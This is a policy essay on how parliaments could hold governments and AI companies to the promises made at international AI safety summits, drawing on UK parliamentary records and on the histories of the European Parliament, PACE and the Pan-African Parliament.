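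On 8 November, six days after the Bletchley summit, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative at the summit (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Clifford gave details that the summit's declaration does not contain. He said that nine companies had agreed to let the governments of the G7 countries and partners such as Singapore, South Korea and Australia test their next models before release. He would not describe the negotiations, but he named open-source models, which anyone can download and change, as one of the main unresolved questions.

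Clifford's appointment ended that Friday, so questions six months later about how the agreement was working would have to go to somebody who had not negotiated it.

The next day the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, made a written statement and an oral one, which Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. Matt Rodda, speaking for the Labour opposition, raised the main difficulty with voluntary promises. He asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced capabilities to join, and whether anything could stop a company that no longer wanted to cooperate. Donelan replied that the testing agreement was "monumental" and that a law would take about a year, while the next models were due within six months, but she described no mechanism for doing either. When Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, asked her to reconsider, she said that the government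 would eventually have to legislate.

Members also asked about groups left out of the summit. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party complained that the devolved governments had no part in it, and Kevin Brennan of Labour raised the same point about the creative industries. Donelan answered that AI was not a devolved matter and that a two-day summit could not include everyone. These questions were fair, but they were about who was invited. Rodda's were the only questions described here that a later minister could have answered with evidence.

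On 23 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit ended, the junior minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons what companies and governments had promised there (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Labour's Chris Bryant asked what legal force the shared thresholds would have in Britain, whether China had signed the ministerial statement, and whether the promises made at Bletchley "have been kept". Bhatti agreed that the commitments were voluntary and said the government would legislate when the time was right. He did not say whether China had signed or what force the thresholds would have.

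It was easy to leave questions open because a general election was weeks away and Parliament was about to be dissolved. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its final report on AI governance to the next government. This was a sensible way to hand over unfinished work, but a new committee would still have to decide to take it up. Labour won the election after promising binding rules for the most powerful AI companies, but more than two years later the UK still had no such law.

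### The testing pledge from announcement to outcome

Ministers' descriptions of the Bletchley testing agreement changed within months. In November 2023 Donelan told members that the government had secured an agreement on government-led testing before deployment. By May 2024 Bhatti was telling them that leaders and companies had agreed to "the principle that states have a role in testing the most advanced models", which does not require companies to have models tested before release.

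The UK government set up the capacity to test AI systems by turning its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. On 1 April 2024 it signed a memorandum with the United States on joint safety research. Two weeks later, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) presented the memorandum as a way to "follow through on commitments" from the Bletchley summit. Bhatti reported in May that the institute had carried out its first tests of advanced systems before their release.

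Bryant then asked whether the companies had shared their models with the institute before deploying them, as the prime minister had said they would. Bhatti spoke about health care, elections, investment and other subjects, but did not address the question. His earlier remark showed that some testing had taken place, but not whether any of the nine companies had released a model without it.

Two years later the arrangement was still voluntary. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the institute worked closely with developers to assess models before release. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system with serious risks, he named the rules on automated decisions and said that most other regulation applied after release. In September 2026, the same committee concluded that the institute had no statutory power.

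Companies have therefore partly kept the pledge, but Parliament cannot measure to what extent. A yearly table of the models the companies released, showing whether the institute tested each one before release, would largely let Parliament measure this. The table would not need to reveal how the institute tests models or what it found.

The agreement also left out Chinese companies. Clifford told the committee in 2023 that these companies did not serve customers abroad, and that such intrusive testing required governments with shared values and a history of security cooperation. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, pointed out that Chinese companies could start serving customers abroad. In early 2025, people around the world began using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek was also not among the 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul, which is the problem Rodda had raised.

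### Who could be questioned and who could not

British legislators checking whether companies have kept their Seoul commitments can question only some of the people involved. Ministers must answer to Parliament, but they can say that the commitments are the companies' responsibility. Officials at the AI Security Institute can appear before a committee on their minister's behalf, but they may have agreed to keep confidential what companies show them.

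Companies sometimes give evidence to committees as well. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Google during its inquiry into AI, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that the committee questioned executives from Meta and Microsoft on 25 February 2026. All three companies signed the Seoul commitments. A committee could ask each company at what threshold it would stop developing a model, whether it has ever come close to that threshold, and who inside the company would make the decision to stop.

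A developer without staff in Britain can decline to appear before a Westminster committee, and Zhipu.ai, the Chinese signatory, is almost out of reach. The South Korean ministers who hosted the summit answer to their own National Assembly. The US Congress could summon executives from most of the best-known signatories, so it is in a much better position to follow up the promises than the British Parliament, even though Britain was the first to ask for them.

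Limits that laboratories agree among themselves would raise the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. If governments are not party to the agreement, no minister would have a duty to explain its terms or to report that a company has broken them.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

On 11 February 2025 the British government declined to sign the Paris declaration and explained its decision first to journalists. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes the prime minister's office saying the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. Figueiredo and Hersey's *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (2025) quotes the minister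 responsible for AI saying the same day that there were parts of the declaration "that we didn't quite agree with".

None of this identified the disputed passages. On 29 April, eleven weeks after the summit, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. Hansard's *AI* (2025) records that the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details".

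Lord Effingham asked about the refusal again on 7 July. Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, who had taken the question in the Lords, replied by letter on 24 July. Twycross (2025) wrote that the declaration did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" around national security. The press had received almost the same phrases at the time of the summit, more than five months earlier. Twycross added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but she did not cite any sentence that the government rejected.

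Refusing to sign can be a good decision. The declaration was vague, and declining a vague text may be more honest than signing it and then forgetting it. But Parliament could not judge the decision without knowing what the government had objected to and what it had proposed instead. The government could have disclosed this without revealing another country's position, since the final text was public and the objections were Britain's own.

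Ministers came to the Commons within a week of each of the first two summits, when they had a success to announce, but they explained Paris only when members questioned them.

### New Delhi and the human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Narayan days after he returned from New Delhi (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Lord Rook asked whether Britain still led the international discussion on AI safety. Narayan said it did, and cited the AI Security Institute, a research fund shared with partner countries, and Britain's role in presenting Bengio's latest report.

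He also said that the talks at Bletchley had been "a very insular, elite conversation" of about 250 people on long-term risks, while the Indian summit drew 250,000 and dealt with harms that people experience now, such as threats to children and violence against women. He considered this shift helpful. It also means that promises from earlier summits can lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. Neither Rook nor Narayan discussed what the New Delhi declaration required of Britain.

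Sir Desmond Swayne got a more specific reply when he asked what stood in the way of ratifying the Framework Convention on AI. Narayan saw no significant obstacle but said that the necessary work was extensive, and that the government had not decided how far the treaty's duties should apply to private companies. Swayne could press him on this because the treaty requires Britain to make a choice, which the summit texts rarely do.

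The inquiry heard other evidence that summit results had not led to action at home. In autumn 2025, a witness complained in evidence published by the UK Parliament that ministers had announced no plans to deal with the broad range of risks in the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

The committee's own report, published on 14 September 2026, mainly called for a new AI law with an independent regulator. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee also wants the UK to keep a leading role at AI summits and seek to join declarations and agreements on AI safety. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, among the activities the law might prohibit,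 with details left to a public consultation. Narayan, by contrast, was satisfied that summits had moved on from long-term risks.

The recommendation on summits comes close to criticizing the decision in Paris, but it is still about the government's participation in summits. A government could follow it by signing every declaration it is offered, because the committee did not ask ministers in its announcement to tell Parliament what they will seek at the next summit or to report on what became of the promises from the last one.

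The government first responded through a spokesperson, who pointed to the AI Security Institute as the best-resourced body of its kind in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The formal reply was due by 14 November 2026. Three days later, *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026) still described it as expected.

### Other parliaments and the count of sixty

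On 20 February 2026, Chungong, the secretary general of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, told the New Delhi summit that "over sixty parliaments" had acted on AI in two years. He also said that parliaments were pivotal in holding governments to "the commitments made at summits like this one" (Chungong, 2026, *Democracy Cannot Be Automated*). The summit's declaration was published the following evening, so people outside the negotiations could not yet know what commitments it contained.

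The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) tracker *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) covered 68 countries as of its 25 May 2026 update, a little over a third of those with a national parliament. Much of the information comes from the parliaments, and the IPU defines action broadly. Singapore is included although, according to its entry, its parliament has had no comprehensive legislative discussion of AI. Switzerland's entry includes an exhibition on art and AI at an open day.

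Nearly all of the recorded activity concerns domestic matters, above all deepfakes, child protection, national strategies and general AI laws. International commitments appear in only a few entries:

- In Portugal, members submitted a resolution in February 2025 that urged ratification of the Framework Convention and more participation in international agreements.
- Morocco's lower house co-hosted a forum in May 2025 that recommended support for an international AI treaty.
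- Brazil, Malaysia and Cyprus held international meetings of legislators, which discussed AI governance but did not examine what any one government had promised.

The entries for Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States do not mention an AI summit, although three of these countries have hosted one. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, a Canadian House of Commons committee questioned the AI minister about the national strategy and future regulation. The French Senate began an inquiry into AI and artistic creation in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

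In India, two parliamentary committees reported in March 2026, weeks after the summit. One proposed that the government assess how AI systems affect children's rights, and the other wanted platforms to remove abusive content within 24 hours. Narayan said ministers had discussed both subjects in New Delhi. But the committees dealt with domestic policy, and the tracker records nothing on what the Indian government had agreed with the 86 others.

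An omission from the IPU's tracker is weak evidence that a parliament did nothing. The United Kingdom's entry leaves out the Commons statements on the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the human rights committee's inquiry, so the tracker could easily have missed similar questions in the Canadian, French or Indian parliaments. The omissions do suggest that neither the IPU nor the parliaments that inform it regard summits as something to track.

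A domestic law can also carry out an international promise without mentioning it. In December 2024 South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one AI law, which set up an AI Safety Research Institute. Leaders at the Seoul summit had agreed seven months earlier to link such institutes in a network. The IPU's count therefore somewhat understates how much parliaments have done to carry out summit promises. Most summit promises need no law, and the count provides almost no information about whether parliaments check those.

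### What parliaments lack

Many parliaments would struggle to check the technical promises even if they tried. *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a UN Development Programme (UNDP) guidance note dated 7 October 2026, gathers evidence on the support that parliaments need and also covers their main concerns about AI and their first steps. The help described in UNDP's *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments* suggests where the gaps are. UNDP proposed to help parliaments track the effects and risks of AI, train specialist members and committees, hold public hearings and improve their digital infrastructure.

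*A Democratic Approach to Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* (Read, 2023), a brief for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), recommended much the same around the time of the Bletchley summit. In a related article, WFD adds that members of parliament should monitor compliance with international AI agreements. It suggests that they summon industry leaders, request records on safety measures and cross-examine experts to test what they hear.

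Following up summit pledges takes staff who can read a company's safety framework and notice what is missing. The UK has a parliamentary science office and an institute that tests AI models, but its parliamentarians still could not find out which models had gone untested. In 2023, the foundation's chief executive expected the institute to report to Parliament as other independent institutions do. But it has remained a government body without a statutory basis, and the minister usually speaks for it.

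Lack of expertise is only part of the explanation. Kramer's question about the words in the Paris declaration and Bryant's question about China's signature required no technical knowledge. A small parliament with two clerks could list its government's summit promises. This would be easier if the IPU added a column for them to its tracker, since dozens of governments endorse the same text.

### A minimum procedure for the next summit

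The British record suggests three steps that would need no new law and little money.

1. Mandate before the summit. About six weeks ahead, when the government told Parliament about Bletchley in 2023, the minister tells a committee what the government wants, what it will refuse and which earlier promises it will raise. The committee takes evidence and publishes its own priorities. In most countries these would not bind the minister, who would still have to explain any departure from them.
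2. Report after it. Within a week, as after Bletchley and Seoul, the minister makes a statement and answers questions. The statement lists each new promise with a deadline. If the government has not signed, it names the passages it objected to and the wording it proposed.
3. Review before the next. The committee goes through the list and marks each promise as kept, partly kept, dropped or impossible to check. It writes to the companies that made pledges and publishes their replies, along with the names of those that did not answer.

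Clifford described something like the third step when he called the Seoul and Paris summits "checkpoints" for the promises made at Bletchley. But governments would have been checking their own promises, with a new host and a new agenda each time. A parliamentary committee can keep the same list of promises from one summit to the next. Denmark's parliament already holds a yearly debate on digital development, based on a government report, and could add summit promises to that debate.

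Elections are the main threat to such a routine, as they were in Britain in 2024. An outgoing committee can publish the list with the unanswered questions marked, so its successor does not have to start again.

A committee would hear the minister in early May, before the Geneva summit on 21–22 June 2027. It could begin by following up on the Seoul summit, asking what became of the shared risk thresholds and which of the companies that promised a safety framework have still not published one.

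## What existing international parliaments have achieved

*Do international parliaments matter?* (Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis, 2022) reports that only three bodies of legislators from several countries existed in 1939. There were 40 by 1990, and governments and parliaments have created over 100 since, including sub-bodies. Very few can block or change a decision.

### Why governments create parliaments and keep them weak

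An international parliament is of little practical use to the governments that create it. Its members are not specialists, many belong to opposition parties, and its majority can change with elections at home. In *The Rise of International Parliaments*, Rocabert, Schimmelfennig, Winzen and colleagues argue that governments set up such bodies for strategic legitimation. Governments imitate a national parliament so that people at home and abroad will regard their international organisation as democratic, but they avoid giving the new parliament powers that would constrain them.

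The group collected data on 73 international organisations between 1945 and 2010, of which 25 had a parliamentary body. It looked at each organisation whenever its members revised the treaty, because revisions were their only real opportunity to add or abolish a parliament. This produced 217 observations. The group then compared three explanations for why some organisations have parliaments: whether the organisation had a broad, open-ended purpose, how much authority governments had delegated to its staff, and how many of its members were democracies.

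An organisation's purpose mattered most to whether it had a parliament. Of the 31 organisations with a broad purpose, such as building a regional community, 22 had one, compared with only three of the roughly 40 with a specific task. Among organisations matched on other characteristics, a broad purpose raised the probability of a parliament by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points. Having democratic members also made a parliament more likely, but this result disappeared with a different measure of democracy. The authority delegated to an organisation made no clear difference.

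These are correlations from a small number of cases, so the group also studied how two organisations decided whether to create a parliament. West African governments put a parliament into their regional treaty in 1993, when few of them were democracies, and borrowed heavily from the EU's design. The parliament did not meet until 2001. The Pacific Islands Forum, most of whose members are democracies, never set out to build a regional community or created a parliament. Similarly, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) find in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* that the mix of democracies and autocracies among an organisation's members affects its design only if the organisation has a general purpose.

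An AI inspectorate would have a specific task, so governments would probably not give it a parliament unless pressed to. The pattern is slightly more encouraging for a UNPA, which would belong to the UN, whose purpose is very broad, than for the separate AI Assembly that Democracy Without Borders proposes. But AI affects jobs, elections and security, so an authority that regulated it might face stronger demands for democratic control than a body such as a fisheries commission.

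The theory also implies that a weak assembly would be hard to strengthen later. If governments mainly want to look democratic, they get most of the benefit when the assembly opens. Its supporters have more leverage before then, while the governments still need something from them.

### What changes when legislators meet

Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis tested whether international parliaments affect what governments do. They expected that the more often legislators met their foreign counterparts, the more similar their governments' foreign policy positions would become, and that the meetings would affect how governments treated their own citizens. In a statistical analysis of many organisations and countries over several decades, they found support for the first expectation but no robust link between the meetings and the protection of civil rights.

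They consider the first result encouraging for supporters of a UNPA, since most of these bodies have little formal authority. It is also encouraging for people who want an AI treaty, because governments with similar positions can agree more easily. It is much less informative about oversight, because governments could converge on weak rules without having to explain anything to a legislator.

The case for an international assembly depends partly on its members not acting as a second set of diplomats. The European Parliament's vote on the Framework Convention on AI in March 2026 divided members far more by party than by country. According to HowTheyVote, a website that compiles the Parliament's roll calls, all 396 voting members of the centre-right, socialist, liberal and green groups were in favour, while no member of the two groups furthest to the right was. The national delegations were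 split. French members voted 36 to 21 in favour, and among Polish members 24 voted in favour, 6 voted against and 19 abstained.

The groups are not always this united. Members often disagree with their own group, frequently because they put national concerns first (Institut Delors, 2026). A vote on inspecting a large European developer could divide the groups along national lines, although a general human rights treaty did not.

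The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has a more mixed membership, including delegations from countries with unfair elections. Its electronic records contain 5,554 votes between 2007 and 2021. Until 2012, at least a tenth of voting members were on the losing side in about half of the votes. By 2021, this was true of 70% of votes. One reason is the growing number of members from parties that reject political pluralism or minority rights, including parties elected in established democracies.

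Members from liberal parties voted similarly whether or not their own country was a liberal democracy. This supports the UNPA campaign's demand that delegations from unfree countries include opposition members. It also means excluding an entire country would remove some of the assembly's most reliable supporters of human rights.

### How the European Parliament gained its powers

The European Parliament began as the Common Assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community, which first met in September 1952. Its 78 members came from the parliaments of six countries. It was mainly consultative, but it could dismiss the High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, with a two-thirds majority.

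In 1970 the member states agreed to give the European Community its own revenue from customs duties and farm levies. National parliaments would no longer vote on that money, so governments gave the European Parliament a say over part of the budget. A treaty signed in 1975 allowed it to reject the whole budget, which it did in December 1979, six months after the first direct elections.

Members of the European Parliament learned to use their limited powers aggressively. In 1980 the Court of Justice annulled a regulation on a sweetener because the governments had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. The governments could still ignore the opinion, but members could now delay it when they wanted concessions. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, let the Parliament block laws in some fields, and the Lisbon Treaty extended this power to most EU legislation in 2009. In March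 1999 the entire European Commission resigned over mismanagement when it became clear that members would otherwise dismiss it.

The table compares the main conditions behind this growth with those of the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and with those of the kind of AI authority Democracy Without Borders proposes.

| Condition | European Community | Panel and Dialogue | AI authority with inspectors |
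|---|---|---|---|
| It makes binding decisions | Yes, from the start | No | Yes, if the treaty allows it |
| It has its own revenue | From the 1970s | No | Possible, for example through fees on developers |
| A court protects the assembly's rights | Yes | No | Only if the treaty provides for one |
| Governments revise the treaty often | Five major revisions between 1986 and 2007 | A review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 | Probably, because the technology changes quickly |
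| All members are democracies | Yes | No | Not if China joins |

The Panel and the Dialogue meet almost none of these conditions. An authority with inspectors could meet most of them if its founders wrote them into the treaty. Fees would be especially useful because legislators could then argue, as European legislators did, that nobody else was voting on the money.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. European governments faced voters and national parliaments that cared whether the Community was democratic. China's government faces no such pressure at home, and if it joined an AI authority, it could veto any treaty change that required unanimity. Without China, the authority would leave out the country with the most leading developers after the United States. Even under far better conditions, the European Parliament did not gain a share in lawmaking until 41 years after its first meeting.

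### The promise to the Pan-African Parliament

The Pan-African Parliament is a more typical case. The African Union (AU) created it under a protocol that came into force in December 2003, and it first met in March 2004. The AU says the ultimate aim is a parliament with full legislative powers and directly elected members. Until then, it has consultative, advisory and budgetary oversight powers.

The Pan-African Parliament was supposed to gain its new powers by 2009, according to Nation's *Kenya pledges to ratify Malabo protocol in push to fortify Pan-African Parliament*. African leaders adopted the necessary treaty, the Malabo Protocol, only in June 2014, and it requires 28 ratifications. The parliament's *Central African Republic ratifies the Malabo Protocol* announced the fifteenth. The total was still 15 in May 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *PAP, Traoré and the farce of Pan-Africanism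 without power* (2026). South Africa, which hosts the parliament, has not ratified the protocol, and neither have Nigeria, Egypt or Ethiopia.

At the average pace since 2014, the other 13 ratifications would take about ten more years. Fortune Charumbira, then the Parliament's president, told Nation that it "may take more than 50 years". His estimate may be closer, since the governments that found ratification easy have presumably done it already.

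African governments can ratify quickly when they want to. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* shows that the agreement on a continental free trade area entered into force 14 months after its adoption. The protocol that created the Pan-African Parliament as an advisory body took less than three years. The African's *Reimagining PAP From Symbolic to Effective Governance* (2026) argues that many governments do not want to give up even limited authority to such a body or face its scrutiny. This closely fits the idea of strategic legitimation, because governments readily approved a parliament without power but went no further.

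The Malabo Protocol would also change less than its supporters suggest. In the text published by the African Union (2014), Article 8 calls the Parliament the AU's "legislative organ", but the Parliament could only propose model laws, which the heads of state would have to approve. It could debate the AU budget and make recommendations, and it would give opinions on treaties that the ministers or heads of state chose to send it. The article excludes the heads of state, the ministers' council and the AU's court from the Parliament's main oversight functions, so those functions would not cover the people who take the most important decisions.

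The Parliament already produces model laws without the protocol. In August 2026 it launched three, on gender equality, labour migration and soil management, which states can adopt or ignore (MyJoyOnline, *Pan-African Parliament launches 3 model laws to advance continental legislative harmonisation*, 2026). A model law on AI could help countries with few specialist lawyers, and the Parliament would need no new powers to produce one. The Parliament presented another reform programme to the head of the AU Commission in November 2026 (Ndong, *UA : Le Parlement panafricain engage un vaste chantier de réformes institutionnelles*, 2026).

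The promise of later powers depended on a second treaty, which governments could leave unratified. An AI Assembly's founding treaty could avoid this by granting specific powers on a fixed date unless governments voted to postpone them. Those who wanted to keep the assembly weak would then have to win that vote. Governments might refuse to sign such a treaty, but the assembly's supporters would at least learn that governments were unwilling to commit to those terms.

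### PACE's influence and its corruption scandal

PACE has had more influence than its formal powers suggest. In September 1949, a month after it first met, its members proposed a European human rights convention with a court. In November 1950, governments signed a weaker version that let each state decide whether to accept the court's jurisdiction. Each government now submits a list of three candidates for judge, and PACE's members elect one or reject the list if the candidates are not good enough.

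After the Cold War, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) used its say over new members to campaign against the death penalty. From 1994 it expected applicants to stop executions immediately and abolish capital punishment within a few years. Ukraine joined in 1995 but continued to execute prisoners. In January 1997 PACE threatened to exclude the Ukrainian delegation, and the executions ended that year. Other European institutions also pressed Ukraine, so PACE was not solely responsible, but it had leverage because the government wanted to keep its place in the assembly. PACE had no comparable leverage over the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI.

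PACE's influence also gave outsiders a reason to bribe its members. In January 2013 the assembly rejected a critical report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan by 125 votes to 79. Campaigners had already accused Azerbaijan of winning members over with expensive gifts and trips, and evidence of payments emerged later. In 2017 PACE appointed three investigators, two of them former judges of the European Court of Human Rights. Their report, published in April 2018, found strong suspicions that several current and former members had engaged in corrupt conduct in Azerbaijan's favour. PACE barred more than a dozen former members from its premises for life.

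The investigators could not force witnesses to testify, but they had a public record of how every member had voted. The secret ballots that the UNPA campaign wants would also protect delegates whom authoritarian governments had paid. A compromise would be to seal the votes and let an independent investigator open them if there is evidence of bribery.

Funders can also put pressure on an entire assembly by withholding money. PACE suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contribution to the Council of Europe in 2017, causing a serious budget shortfall. In 2019, PACE readmitted the delegation with full voting rights, although Russia still occupied Crimea. An AI authority that relied on a few large contributors, or on fees from a few large companies, would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

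### Four objections

Critics of international parliaments most often say that they have no power, which is largely correct. In the data set, which runs to 2010, the East African Community's assembly is the only one apart from the European Parliament that shares lawmaking with governments. Governments must consult only six assemblies before they change an organisation's treaties. The best reply is that an assembly can matter without a vote on the final decision, as PACE did with the death penalty and as the convergence in foreign policy suggests. But PACE also needed leverage, which came from its say over who could join, and an AI assembly that could only adopt resolutions would have none.

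Of the critics' objections, the fear that parliamentary procedure is too slow for AI has the least support in the records. PACE took 29 days to give its opinion on the Framework Convention. The European Parliament took eight months to give its consent, but governments didn't request it until ten months after the EU signed. The Malabo Protocol has been awaiting government action for more than twelve years. Parliaments can also use a long procedure to catch up with the technology. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and members of the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models in 2023.

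An assembly of several hundred people could not decide overnight whether a company must switch off a dangerous system. In an emergency, inspectors or a small board would need the power to act first, and the assembly could then examine their decision within a fixed period.

The third complaint is that legislators do not understand the technology. This is partly true: Bergamini's report to PACE classified all existing AI as narrow even after her committee had heard from OpenAI and Mistral AI. But ministers are rarely experts either, and they rely on staff. The European Parliament has full-time members, its own research service and a panel on science and technology, while members of PACE and the IPU serve part-time. An AI Assembly could hire a dozen engineers for far less than one large inspection programme costs. The Malabo Protocol would give members of the Pan-African Parliament more time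 by requiring them to leave their national parliaments, but they would lose the right to question ministers there.

The evidence of capture by governments is strong and extends beyond the PACE scandal. In December 2022 Belgian police arrested a vice-president of the European Parliament and several other people in an investigation into payments linked to Qatar and Morocco. Both governments and the vice-president denied wrongdoing. An assembly with real power over AI would be a much more valuable target than PACE or the European Parliament.

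There is less evidence of capture by companies, and most of it concerns lobbying, which also reaches governments. In 2022, OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Defenders of parliaments can fairly reply that a few hundred politicians from rival parties are harder to bribe or persuade than a handful of officials, and that parliaments hold more of their debates in public. This is a reason to prefer a large assembly to a small committee, but a large assembly still needs rules. Members of an AI Assembly should declare their gifts, travel and shareholdings, and wait some years before working for a developer. An outside body should investigate complaints and be able to ask national prosecutors for help. The Malabo Protocol already has one useful rule of this kind, which allows the Pan-African Parliament to lift a member's immunity.

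### How legislators can see secret material

Many of the documents an AI overseer would want to read are sensitive. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help somebody make one. Companies also want to keep their training methods and unreleased products from competitors. If the assembly can't see these documents, it has to accept the summary that a government or company chooses to give it.

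The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee shows how a small group of legislators can handle secrets. It has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then votes on its own members. They are bound by the Official Secrets Act, meet in private and can require the intelligence agencies to provide information, although a minister can refuse some requests. The committee sends each report to the prime minister, who can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. Asterisks mark these gaps in the published version.

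The arrangement works, but the government keeps much control over it. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the treatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted. It sent a report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in appointing new members. That same month the new members showed some independence by choosing a different chair from the one the prime minister wanted.

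A similar committee could find out which companies have released models without government testing, something the House of Commons has been unable to do since the Bletchley summit. Its members could read the AI Security Institute's records and publish the number of untested releases. They would need a stronger rule on publication than the intelligence committee has, such as a 60-day limit on the government's review. Members who saw commercial secrets would also have to give up any shares in AI companies.

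An international committee would be much harder to set up, because governments do not trust one another's legislators. American officials would be very unlikely to share an evaluation of a model's hacking abilities with a Chinese member, and vice versa. The AI authority could instead send its full findings about each company to a restricted committee in the national parliament of the country where the company is based. The international committee would receive a shorter version, with the company's name, the rule it had broken, the date and the deadline for correcting it. A government that wanted to withhold even that would have to give the committee its reasons in writing.
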